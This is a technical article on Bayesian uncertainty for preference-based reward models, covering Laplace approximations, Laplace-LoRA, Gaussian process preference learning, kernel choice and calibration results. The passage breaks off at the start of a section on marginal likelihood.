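The curves σ(x) and Φ(x√(π/8)) have the same slope at zero, so the second can stand in for the first. Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable ε is less than a. The average of Φ(x√(π/8)) over a normal margin x is then the probability that ε − x√(π/8) is negative. That difference is normal with mean −m√(π/8) and variance 1 + πv/8, so the probability is Φ(m√(π/8) / √(1 + πv/8)). Changing back to the logistic curve gives

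P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

Uncertainty shrinks each margin towards zero by a factor that depends on the margin's variance, v. A margin of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 when v is 0, 0.92 when v is 4 and 0.81 when v is 16. Shrinking the margin never changes which response is favoured, so it affects calibration but not accuracy.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) found in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that approximations of this kind did considerably worse than averaging over random draws. They suspect that the approximations ignore the covariance between the scores of different answers. In a preference model, computing v from the difference d already includes that covariance, so the objection is weaker here.

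### Four labels worked through

In the earlier case, four annotators all choose the response that cites a source, and the model has one weight, w, and a feature difference of 1. Maximum likelihood gave no finite estimate of w. With a prior variance of 1, the slope of the log posterior is 4(1 − σ(w)) − w.

At w = 0 the slope is 2 and the Hessian is 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2, so the first Newton step moves the weight to 1. The second moves it to 1.04, where it stays. The Hessian there is 4 × 0.193 + 1 = 1.77, so the approximate posterior is a normal distribution with mean 1.04 and variance 1/1.77 = 0.56.

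| New pair | m | v | Plain σ(m) | Softened | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature difference 1 | 1.04 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Feature difference 3 | 3.13 | 5.08 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The last column averages σ over the true posterior by numerical integration. Softening hardly changes the prediction for a pair like the ones already labelled, because the prior has already moderated it by keeping the weight near 1. It matters much more for the second pair, which lies outside the range of the data. Tripling the feature difference triples the margin but multiplies its variance by nine. As the difference grows further, the plain probability approaches 1, but the softened one levels off at 0.90 because, under this prior, four labels leave the weight too uncertain to justify near-certainty about any pair.

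### A small head with 1,400 and 3,500 labels

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply the Laplace approximation to a reward model built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Its head has about 512 weights, few enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They use the posterior to help choose which responses to compare. A language model writes several candidates, and they take the one that scores highest under a random draw from the posterior. They then choose a second response by its predicted score, by the variance of the predicted preference probability, or by a mixture of the two. They get the labels from PairRM, an existing reward model, instead of people, and update their own reward model after every 200 labels.

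| How the rival was chosen | Accuracy with 1,400 labels (mean of three runs) | Accuracy with 3,500 labels (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as in ordinary RLHF | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| By variance only | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| By an equal mixture | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| By predicted score only | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Every Bayesian version beat the ordinary one, but the evidence is weak. The first column comes from tests on 500 prompts, so sampling error alone is about two percentage points. The ordinary method did worse with more labels, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. The best result with 3,500 labels came from the rule that ignores variance when choosing the rival, so it shows little about whether the variances were right. Cercola and colleagues report no measure of calibration.

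Their experiments do show the computational advantage. On a test function with ten variables, a Gaussian process method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while a neural network with a Laplace head completed all 4,000. The computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, but the head's Hessian stays the same size.

### Extending the method to LoRA weights

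Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains the inner layers of a network with far fewer resources than full training. It keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to these added weights and called the method Laplace-LoRA.

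The reward is no longer a linear function of the uncertain weights, so they linearise it. Near the fitted weights θ̂,

r(θ) ≈ r(θ̂) + g · (θ − θ̂)

where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the added weights. The gradient takes the place of the embedding, and the variance of a margin becomes (g_A − g_B)ᵀ H⁻¹ (g_A − g_B). The main new cost comes at prediction, because each gradient requires a backward pass through the network.

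The Hessian is also far too large to store. Llama2-7B has about 6 million LoRA weights at rank 8, so H would have 36 trillion entries, or roughly 144 terabytes. Yang and colleagues reduce it in three steps:

1. They replace the Hessian of the likelihood with the Fisher information, which uses only first derivatives and can never imply a negative variance.
2. They use Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC), which treats the adapter matrices as independent of one another and approximates the curvature of each by combining two smaller matrices. One averages products of the matrix's inputs and the other averages products of the gradients at its outputs. For an A matrix of 8 by 4,096, this replaces about a billion entries with 16.8 million.
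3. The larger of the two factors is still as big as W₀, so they store only a low-rank version of it and build that version up gradually, without ever forming the full matrix.

A simpler version that ignores all correlations between weights didn't improve calibration consistently.

### How well Laplace-LoRA is calibrated

Yang and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which have correct answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about preferences. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency after grouping predictions into bins. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) report the training set sizes in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*.

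| Dataset | Training questions | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, Laplace on the output layer only | ECE, Laplace on all LoRA weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 640 | 31.2% | 22.8% | 2.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 2,250 | 13.4% | 11.6% | 5.4% |
| Winogrande, medium | 2,560 | 23.0% | 22.6% | 7.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,960 | 16.1% | 15.8% | 6.4% |

The Laplace approximation barely changed accuracy. On the smallest dataset, accuracy was 67.4% before and 67.3% after, while log loss fell from 3.15 to 0.60. The ordinary model was so overconfident that its log loss was far worse than the 0.69 it would have had by predicting 0.5 for every two-choice question. The prior variance was set from the training data alone, using the marginal likelihood.

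Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar subjects. A model trained on OpenBookQA's science questions had an ECE of 35.2% on law and 34.2% on health. Laplace-LoRA reduced these to 24.7% and 17.9%, which are still large errors. A reward model trained on one kind of prompt and used on another could have the same problem.

Those 2023 results came from Llama2-7B, and later tests on newer models are less favourable. When Samplawski and colleagues (2025) reran the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, Laplace-LoRA reduced ECE from 6.4% to 1.9% on OpenBookQA, but raised it from 4.2% to 33.8% on ARC-Easy and from 10.1% to 37.9% on the harder ARC-Challenge. The model answered 95% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, so the error there must come mostly from confidence that was too low. Samplawski and colleagues do not identify the cause.

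The Laplace approximation can also work poorly with very small training sets. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) started with 10 labelled questions about plotted functions and added 10 at a time. The other Bayesian methods had a lower log loss than ordinary fine-tuning, but Laplace-LoRA did not. The researchers suspect that so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature. A linear head avoids part of this problem because its Hessian can be computed exactly, but with 10 labels the prior still largely determines the posterior in most directions.

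Reports of memory use conflict because they cover different stages. Yang and colleagues found a memory overhead of 1–5% for fine-tuning and collecting the curvature. Samplawski and colleagues (2025) measured prediction with a 32-billion-parameter model, and the method needed more than 80 gigabytes even when processing one question at a time. Ono and colleagues also ran out of memory when they computed a separate gradient for each response through a whole reward model, so they limited their method to the head.

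Newer variants mostly try to make the posterior smaller or avoid computing curvature:

- Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, freeze both thin matrices and train only a small square matrix between them. At rank 8 this leaves 64 uncertain weights per layer matrix instead of 65,536, so correlations among them are affordable.
- *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds random noise to an already trained adapter. A search finds the largest noise level that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a chosen tolerance.
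- The method that Samplawski and colleagues proposed in 2025 learns a mean and a variance for only eight numbers per adapted matrix at rank 8, while the model is being trained. This added 912 parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model.
- *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) replaces the normal posterior with a more flexible distribution, also learned during training. Its calibration gains were largest when the test data differed most from the training data, and methods applied after training remained effective for small differences.

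Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, skip adapter training and measure the curvature around the released model. This adds uncertainty without moving the central estimate, which would be convenient for a reward model that a developer can't retrain. However, because the adapter matrix B starts at zero, small changes to the other adapter matrix, A, have no effect on the output. The data therefore provide no information about A, and its uncertainty comes entirely from the prior.

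In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model, using the Bradley-Terry likelihood and labels from a larger reward model. They report a variance for each response and subtract a penalty based on it when choosing among responses. This variance can include uncertainty about the constant for each prompt, so adding the variances of two responses would not give the variance of their margin.

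### Skewed posteriors

The posterior is often skewed, particularly when the labels are unanimous, and a normal distribution can't capture that skew. Four agreeing labels nearly rule out a strongly negative weight but fit a weight of 5 about as well as a weight of 10, so only the prior makes very large weights unlikely. With a prior variance of 1, the skew is mild, and the exact posterior has a mean of 1.10 and a variance of 0.59, close to the approximation.

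With a prior standard deviation of 5, the same four labels give a MAP weight of 3.36 and a Laplace variance of 5.9. The normal approximation puts 8% of its probability below zero, where people would prefer the response without a source. The exact posterior puts 0.6% there and has a mean of 5.0. For a fifth pair like the first four, the exact prediction is 0.95, and the plain prediction of 0.97 is closer to it than the softened prediction of 0.86. Softening can therefore make a model underconfident if the prior is wide and the labels are separable, as they usually are in a large embedding.

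*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that the Laplace approximation is accurate near the MAP estimate but can be poor where the curvature is high. A narrower prior reduces this problem if annotator agreement rates support one. If the head has only about 20 weights, as in Thonet and colleagues' models of individual users, sampling from the exact posterior is also practical and requires no assumption about its shape.

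### What a frozen network leaves out

A posterior over the head assumes that the embedding is right. The two arithmetic answers discussed earlier, one right and one wrong, have nearly the same embedding, so m and v are both close to zero. The head therefore predicts about 0.5 with almost no epistemic uncertainty, just as it would for two answers that divide people evenly. This error doesn't show up in v, which measures uncertainty about the weights on existing features but not the possibility that a feature is missing.

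*RewardUQ* found that heads on frozen embeddings did much better when the network had already been trained as a reward model. On a general-purpose language model, these heads did worse than methods that also trained the inner layers.

Training the inner layers and then applying Laplace only to the head creates a different problem, because the head's posterior doesn't account for overfitting in the embedding. This probably explains why Laplace on the output layer reduced ECE on the medium Winogrande dataset only from 23.0% to 22.6%. Cercola and colleagues' reward model has the same problem, because they trained about 6 million weights in the last two layers but computed uncertainty for only the 512 or so in the head.

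A larger prior variance on the head can partly compensate for errors made elsewhere in the network. When Yang and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data to choose the prior variance and the stopping point, output-layer Laplace reached an ECE of 3.8% on the same dataset, slightly better than the 4.8% for Laplace over all LoRA weights. This adjustment can give good average probabilities, but there is less reason to trust the head's variance to identify which pairs are uncertain.

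### Dropping the Hessian weights

Each label enters the Hessian with weight σ(mᵢ)(1 − σ(mᵢ)). The weight falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4, because a label that the model already expects carries little information. *RewardUQ* follows Das and colleagues in replacing all these weights with 1. The original weights change whenever the fit changes, so keeping them means recomputing the whole sum after each new batch of labels. With every weight set to 1, the developer can add the new pairs' terms to the old matrix.

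The simplified Hessian overstates the information in each label by a factor of at least four. In the four-label example, it is 4 + 1 = 5 instead of 1.77, which lowers the posterior variance from 0.56 to 0.20 and raises the softened probability for the pair with a feature difference of 3 from 0.86 to 0.92.

If all the weights were equal, rescaling the prior and the intervals would correct the error exactly. In practice the weights differ, so the simplified version treats labels on easy pairs as more informative than they are, and a single multiplier can't correct that. The shortcut is also unnecessary for small datasets. With 5,000 labels and a 4,096-dimensional embedding, recomputing the full Hessian takes roughly 84 billion multiplications, which current hardware can do in seconds.

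## Fitting a Gaussian process reward model

When written in terms of the labelled pairs, the margin variance of a linear head depends on the embeddings only through dot products such as dᵢ · d. Replacing these products with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, lets the reward be a nonlinear function of the embedding. For example, the reward can then be highest for answers of medium length, which is impossible if it is linear in length. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between the rewards of responses x and x′. The corresponding prior over reward functions is a Gaussian process, under which the rewards of any finite set of responses are jointly normal.

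Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined this prior with the probit preference model. Each reward f has prior mean 0, and the noise has the same standard deviation σ for every response, so the probability of preferring a to b is Φ(z) with z = (f(a) − f(b)) / (√2 σ). Collecting the rewards of all labelled responses in a vector f and their prior covariances in a matrix K, the MAP estimate minimises

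S(f) = −Σ log Φ(zᵢ) + ½ fᵀ K⁻¹ f

Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so Newton's method can find the best fit without getting stuck in a poorer one. The Laplace approximation then gives the rewards a posterior covariance of (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where Λ holds the second derivatives of the first term. If a new pair's margin has posterior mean m and variance v, the prediction is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( m / √(2σ² + v) )

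This average is exact for a normal posterior, whereas the logistic version in the last section needed an approximation. The model is a Bayesian linear head with a probit likelihood when the kernel is τ² φ(x) · φ(x′).

### How one comparison informs another

A label on the pair (a, b) changes the prediction for (c, d) only if the two margins are correlated under the prior. Their covariance follows from expanding the product of the two differences:

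Cov(f(a) − f(b), f(c) − f(d)) = k(a, c) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) + k(b, d)

It is large when a resembles c and b resembles d. Any constant that all responses to one prompt share cancels out.

This expression is a kernel defined on pairs instead of single responses. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) calls it the preference kernel and credits Houlsby and colleagues with deriving it in 2011. If every response appears in only one comparison, 1,000 labels involve 2,000 responses, and inverting the matrix over pairs takes about an eighth of the arithmetic of inverting the matrix over responses. If annotators compare the same ten responses repeatedly, the matrix over responses is smaller.

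Suppose three responses, A, B and C, each have a reward with prior variance 1, and the noise in a margin also has variance 1 (so σ² = 0.5). The kernel similarity is 0.2 between A and B, 0.8 between A and C, and 0.1 between B and C. One annotator prefers A to B, and nobody has labelled C.

The margin of A over B has prior variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6, or 2.6 with noise. For C over B the figures are 1.8 and 2.8. The covariance between the two margins is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.5, so the noisy margins have a correlation of 1.5 / √(2.6 × 2.8) = 0.56. For two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ, the probability that the second is positive given that the first is positive is

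½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

| New comparison | Prior variance of the margin | Covariance with the labelled margin | Probability that the first response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, new annotator | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| C against B | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| A against C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

One label is therefore nearly as informative about C as about A. Part of this effect comes from B having already lost once, which would give C a 0.61 probability of beating B even if the three responses were unrelated. Most of the rest comes from the similarity between C and A.

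Neural reward models that assign a separate variance to each score have no covariance term. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) adds the two variances to get the variance of the margin, which for A against C, before any label, would give 2 instead of 0.4. Fang and colleagues also add two variances, but theirs describe inconsistency among annotators, for which independence is easier to justify.

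### What common kernels assume about text

The most common kernel is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two embeddings and ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which rewards stay similar. The Matérn 3/2 kernel, (1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ), allows rougher reward functions.

| Distance in length-scales | RBF similarity | Matérn 3/2 similarity |
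|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Under either kernel, the prior makes a large margin unlikely between the two arithmetic answers that differ in one digit. At a distance of a tenth of a length-scale, the margin has a prior standard deviation of 0.10 under the RBF kernel and 0.16 under the Matérn, compared with 1.41 for unrelated responses. The model would learn the difference a little faster with the Matérn kernel.

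A less obvious problem is that an RBF kernel may not carry a preference learned on one topic over to another. Suppose an embedding has one number for topic and another for whether the response cites a source, and annotators compare a response that cites a source with one that does not on each of two topics. A linear kernel makes the two margins perfectly correlated, so everything learned on one topic applies to the other. Under an RBF kernel their correlation is exp(−t² / 2), where t is the distance between the topics in length-scales. It is 0.61 at one length-scale and 0.01 at three. A model with a short length-scale could therefore learn from a hundred labels on cooking that people prefer responses with citations, yet predict a probability close to 0.5 for the same comparison in law.

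That caution may be justified, since people may want citations in one field and not in another, but it makes poor use of a small set of labels. A developer can give topic a longer length-scale than other features, or add a linear kernel to an RBF kernel, since the sum of two valid kernels is also valid. The linear part then captures general preferences that hold across prompts, and the RBF part captures local exceptions.

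Large embeddings make the length-scale harder to choose. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) uses a kernel that multiplies one Matérn factor for each feature. If two texts differ by one length-scale in each of 300 features, their similarity is 0.48³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁵, and a label on one text provides no information about the other. A common rule, setting each length-scale to the median difference between texts in that feature, causes this problem. With 32,310 features, Simpson and Gurevych therefore multiplied the medians by 20 times the square root of the number of features, a factor of about 3,600. They chose this factor by comparing accuracy on the training labels.

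The correction pushes similarities far in the other direction, so two texts that differ by the median in every feature now have a similarity of 0.996. When all distances are this short relative to the length-scale, the RBF similarity is close to 1 − d² / 2ℓ², and the covariance between two margins reduces to (φ(a) − φ(b)) · (φ(c) − φ(d)) / ℓ², which is the prior of a linear head. With so many features, the Matérn product behaves almost the same way, so their model was probably close to linear. Using the marginal likelihood is a more principled way to set length-scales.

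### Anchoring the reward at a reference point

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, remove the undetermined constant by setting the reward of one reference point, r, to zero. They do this inside the RBF kernel:

k_r(a, b) = k(a, b) − k(a, r) k(b, r)

Since k(r, r) = 1, the variance at the reference point is 0. The new kernel is the covariance of f after conditioning on f(r) = 0. Bıyık and colleagues argue that this adds no assumption, because adding a constant to any reward function to make it zero at r leaves every preference unchanged.

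Their argument holds for a single reward function but not for the prior, because observing f(r) = 0 also lowers the prior variance of the margin between a and b by (k(a, r) − k(b, r))². In the three-response example, using B as the reference point reduces the variance of A's margin over B from 1.6 to 0.96. The probability that A would beat B again falls from 0.71 to 0.66, and the probability for C falls from 0.69 to 0.63. A reference point far from all the responses has almost no effect.

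A developer who wants a zero point without this side effect can subtract f(r) from every reward function drawn from the prior. The kernel then becomes k(a, b) − k(a, r) − k(b, r) + k(r, r), and the covariances between margins are unchanged. With either method, one reference point fixes only one constant, and a language reward model has an undetermined constant for every prompt, so working with margins is simpler.

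### Approximating the posterior

Under the probit model, a label means that a noisy margin was positive. The exact posterior is therefore the joint normal prior restricted to positive noisy margins for all the labelled pairs. This restriction makes the distribution lopsided, and statisticians call the result a skew Gaussian process. Drawing from the prior and discarding draws that disagree with the labels would work for one label, but with 50 unrelated pairs only about one draw in 2⁵⁰ would be kept. Benavoli and Azzimonti use a sampler that never rejects a draw.

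The alternatives replace the skewed posterior with a normal distribution. The Laplace approximation centres this distribution at the posterior's peak. Expectation propagation (EP) replaces the likelihood of each label in turn with a normal curve, chosen so that the approximate posterior has the same mean and variance as it would with that label's exact likelihood. Variational methods search for the normal distribution with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior.

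| Method | A beats B again | C beats B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.71 | 0.69 | a formula for one label, many correlated draws for more |
| Laplace | 0.69 | 0.67 | a few Newton steps, cubic in the number of responses |
| Expectation propagation | 0.71 | 0.69 | repeated passes, also cubic, with no guarantee of convergence |
| Variational | 0.71 | 0.69 | repeated updates, which can use small batches of labels |

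Laplace is slightly underconfident because the peak of the margin's posterior is at 0.68 while its mean is 0.79. The error grows quickly as the prior gets wider. If the margin of A over B has a prior variance of 25 instead of 1.6, the exact probability that A wins again is 0.91, while EP gives 0.88 and Laplace gives 0.77. The linear head showed the same weakness with unanimous labels and a wide prior.

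Bıyık and colleagues chose Laplace because it is fast, though they acknowledge that EP is more accurate. Simpson and Gurevych avoid Laplace and cite a comparison in which it did worse than EP at classification. Their own variational method replaces the probit likelihood with a normal one and approximates Φ with a straight line around the current estimate. Its results may therefore differ from those in the variational row of the table. With a few hundred responses, the matrices are small and speed matters little, so there is a good case for EP or sampling unless the prior is narrow.

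### Inducing points

With N distinct responses, the standard methods all take time proportional to N³ and memory proportional to N². Simpson and Gurevych say the plain form of their variational method is practical only up to a few hundred data points.

Inducing points remove this limit. The developer picks M locations in the embedding space, with M much smaller than N, and learns a posterior only for the rewards there. The kernel is then used to interpolate between these rewards, which gives the estimate K_NM K_MM⁻¹ u for all other responses. Here u is the vector of rewards at the inducing points, K_NM holds the similarities between responses and inducing points, and K_MM holds those among the inducing points. Only K_MM needs inverting, which takes on the order of M³ operations instead of N³. For 10,000 responses and 500 inducing points, M³ is 125 million and N³ is a trillion.

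Each update still takes longer as the dataset grows, because it goes through all the labels. Stochastic variational inference instead uses a random batch of P labels at each step, so a step takes time proportional to PM² + P²M + M³, whatever the size of the dataset. Simpson and Gurevych place the inducing points at the centres of embedding clusters and recommend batches of at least 200 labels.

When the inducing points provide little information about a response, the method leaves its variance near the prior value, so poor coverage is more likely to make the model uncertain than overconfident. However, clusters of language-model embeddings may mostly reflect topic. Two answers to the same prompt could then lie near the same inducing point, and the model would have trouble learning to distinguish them.

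### Robots with two features

Gaussian processes suit problems with few inputs, such as the robot experiments of Bıyık and colleagues. A robot arm played a form of mini-golf, controlling only the speed and angle of its shot. Ten people each gave eight targets different scores, which were hidden from the robot, and then compared pairs of shots. Each method learned from 15 comparisons per person and was tested on five more, chosen at random.

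| Reward model | Choice of comparisons | Test accuracy | Rating of the final shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | by information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | at random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | by information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

A linear reward always has its maximum at the edge of the possible shots, so it cannot favour a target in the middle, which explains the poor ratings. The Gaussian process was more accurate than the linear model only with well-chosen comparisons, and matched it with random ones. The test is also small, with 50 answers in total from ten people.

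In simulations with two and four features and up to 200 comparisons, the Gaussian process did better than a linear model when the true reward was quadratic and eventually matched it when the true reward was linear. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh et al., 2023) later added a swimming robot with ten features. When the robot's true reward was linear, the Gaussian process still trailed the linear model after 200 comparisons. The Gaussian process's flexibility was already a disadvantage in that task with ten features, and embeddings have thousands.

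The simulations report the log score as well as accuracy, but the test answers contain no noise. A model that favors the correct answer therefore gets a better log score the closer its probabilities are to 0 or 1. The scores don't show whether the model would be calibrated for a person who sometimes gives different answers to the same question.

### Convincing arguments

The main study on text is *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2018). It uses 1,052 arguments from online debates on 16 topics, with crowd workers' judgments of which of two arguments was more convincing. The model trains on 31 of the 32 topic-and-side combinations and predicts preferences for the remaining one, so it is always tested on a new debate.

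Simpson and Gurevych first ran the model on toy graphs of up to five arguments to see how it handles conflicting labels, repeating each graph 25 times with different arguments. When the labels formed a cycle, with each of three arguments preferred to the next, the Gaussian process gave all three equal scores. It also weakly favoured a fourth argument, which had been preferred to a fifth, over two of those three. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier without a reward function, ranked those two above the fourth, though no label supported this. In another graph, one label contradicted two separate chains of preferences, and the Gaussian process gave it less weight than the chains. Adding nine "undecided" answers made the Gaussian process's predictions less confident. The SVM could not use such answers.

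The larger experiment used 16,927 crowd labels, one per pair, including conflicting and undecided ones. The test labels came from a cleaned version of the data that combined several workers' answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process on rewards | 77% | 0.50 |
| SVM regression on scores fitted with the same likelihood | 75% | 0.55 |
| Gaussian process classifier on pairs | 73% | 0.53 |
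| Recurrent neural network (BiLSTM) | 73% | 0.55 |
| SVM classifier | 70% | 0.58 |

For comparison, predicting 0.5 every time gives 0.69, and giving every favourite a 77% chance while being right 77% of the time gives 0.54. The model's confidence therefore carried some information, but not much, about which predictions were right. Calibration is also hard to judge from this result, because the model learned from single workers' answers but was tested against a cleaned consensus. A model that gave the correct probabilities for a single worker's answers would look underconfident on this test.

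The reward model's advantage came from noise in the labels. On 11,642 cleaned labels, the classifier that takes both arguments as input did best, with 81% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 0.43, compared with 79% and 0.47 for the Gaussian process on rewards with the same median length-scale rule. The reward model gives each argument a single score, so it has to reconcile conflicting labels, which helps when many of them are wrong. The classifier doesn't have this constraint, but it also gives no scores for ranking. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* deliberately drops the constraint so that the model can represent cyclic preferences. With few labels, assuming a single score per argument is usually safer because, as Benavoli and Azzimonti note, models of whole pairs need a lot of data to learn that preferences are consistent.

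The evidence on small datasets comes from a simulation that began with two labelled pairs. Each model repeatedly received labels for the two pairs about which it was least confident. The Gaussian process reached 70% accuracy with 100 labels, while the SVM and the neural network still had not with 400. The neural network got worse after 100 labels. Simpson and Gurevych suggest that an overfitted model can be confidently wrong about some pairs, and then never selects the pairs whose labels would correct it. Because each model selected its own pairs, the result reflects the quality of both its predictions and its confidence, and doesn't show how the models would compare on the same 100 labels.

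These results depend heavily on the features. The figures above use 32,010 linguistic features, such as word counts, grammar patterns and spelling errors, plus the 300-dimensional average of the argument's word embeddings from GloVe, an older embedding set. With the GloVe averages alone, accuracy on the cleaned labels fell to 71% and the cross-entropy rose to 1.12, far worse than predicting 0.5 every time. The model still made confident mistakes, despite its Bayesian posterior, when the kernel measured the wrong kind of similarity. Among the 25 arguments that the GloVe-only version misjudged most often and the version with linguistic features got right, the GloVe-only version overrated ten that were full of exclamation marks and capitals.

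The placement of the inducing points also affected accuracy. When the clustering was repeated from 20 random starting points, accuracy on one debate had a standard deviation of three percentage points, so developers should try several starts rather than rely on a single fit. Fitting with 500 inducing points took about ten minutes per debate on a desktop computer.

### A consensus and personal deviations

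The same model can represent disagreement among people. In their 2019 paper, Simpson and Gurevych write the reward that person j gives to response x as

f(x, j) = t(x) + Σ v_c(x) w_c(j)

The function t is the consensus. Each v_c is a pattern of taste that some people share, and w_c(j) is how strongly person j shares it. All of these have Gaussian process priors. Patterns that the labels don't support shrink towards zero, so the developer only has to set the number of patterns high enough. The method is called crowdGPPL.

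They compared it with a single model for everyone and with a separate Gaussian process for each person. Each cell below gives accuracy on people's own choices, then cross-entropy.

| Data | Labels per person | One shared model | Separate models | Consensus plus deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of sushi, 100 people | 5 | 65%, 0.62 | 67%, 0.64 | 71%, 0.56 |
| 10 kinds of sushi, 100 people | 20 | 65%, 0.62 | 83%, 0.40 | 84%, 0.33 |
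| 100 kinds of sushi, 5,000 people | 10 | 65%, 0.62 | 75%, 0.60 | 76%, 0.50 |
| Arguments, 1,442 crowd workers | about 11 | 71%, 0.56 | not tested | 72%, 0.58 |

In the sushi data, pooling labels across people improves the predicted probabilities more than the accuracy. With ten labels per person, accuracy is only one point higher than with separate models, but cross-entropy falls from 0.60 to 0.50. These data are unusually easy to learn from because the labels come from each person's complete ranking and never contradict one another. Ten kinds of sushi also form only 45 pairs, so 20 labels imply many of the others.

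The argument data are closer to a language reward model's task, and the gain there was small. Modelling deviations raised accuracy on the consensus from 77% to 79%, but cross-entropy worsened from 0.51 to 0.52. In predictions for individual workers with more than 50 training labels, accuracy rose from 72% to 74% and cross-entropy stayed at 0.55. So the extra flexibility made the model slightly better at predicting which argument people preferred, but did not make its probabilities more reliable.

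### Language-model embeddings and newer alternatives

Averaged GloVe vectors ignore word order, so "the answer is right, not wrong" and "the answer is wrong, not right" have the same embedding. A language model's embedding distinguishes them, which should make a kernel's similarities more meaningful. This may not help, since Simpson and Gurevych also tried two kinds of sentence embedding and found them substantially worse than the GloVe averages. If the embedding comes from a trained reward model, a linear kernel may already capture most of the differences in quality. The argument study didn't test a linear head on such embeddings, so it doesn't show whether a curved kernel is worth its additional settings. Developers can fit both models to the same labels and compare their log scores on new labels.

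Recent work with kernels has mostly changed other parts of the method. In *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025) ask people who are teaching a robot to report one of four levels of confidence with each choice. After calibration for each user, the reported level sets the noise in the probit likelihood for that label. In the three-response example, a confident label with a noise variance of 0.25 would raise the probability that A beats B again from 0.71 to 0.76, and a hesitant one with a variance of 4 would lower it to 0.64. Annotators of chatbot responses often give graded answers already, so the same method would use information that developers now discard.

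*DT-PBO* (2025) replaces the kernel with a decision tree that people can read. Responses in the same leaf share one reward, and the rewards of different leaves are independent under the prior. The method was competitive with Gaussian processes on eight test functions and ran much faster. However, it uses the same labels to choose the tree's splits and to estimate the rewards, and the posterior treats the splits as fixed, so the posterior uncertainty will tend to be too small.

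*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, to predict a new comparison from up to 16 labelled ones in the prompt, without a kernel. The output is a beta distribution over the preference probability, with a mean and a concentration that expresses confidence. More examples raised accuracy on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, from 60.5% to 70.8%. On moral dilemmas, the model had a lower calibration error than a language model used as a judge.

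The concentration has a different meaning from a Gaussian process variance. Hong and colleagues prove that their training loss is lowest at a concentration of 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of examples in the prompt and λ is a setting the developer chooses. This target rises with every added example, including examples unrelated to the new pair. In a Gaussian process, a label on one comparison reduces the variance of another comparison's margin only to the extent that the two comparisons are similar under the kernel.

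## Setting hyperparameters by marginal likelihood

A linear head needs a prior variance, a Gaussian process needs a length-scale, and both need an assumption about noise. Developers can't choose these hyperparameters by how well the model fits its training labels. Widening the prior weakens the penalty on large weights, so the widest prior always fits best. The marginal likelihood is a better criterion because it can fall as the prior widens. It is the probability of the observed labels averaged over the prior, and computing it requires no held-out data. For weights w whose prior has standard deviation τ, it is

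Z(τ) = ∫ P(labels | w) p(w | τ) dw

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the marginal likelihood as the probability of generating the dataset from weights drawn at random from the prior. A very narrow prior gives almost every label a probability near one half, while a very wide one puts most of its probability on reward functions that the labels contradict. The prior width with the highest marginal likelihood is often between these extremes.

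### Fit minus a penalty for flexibility

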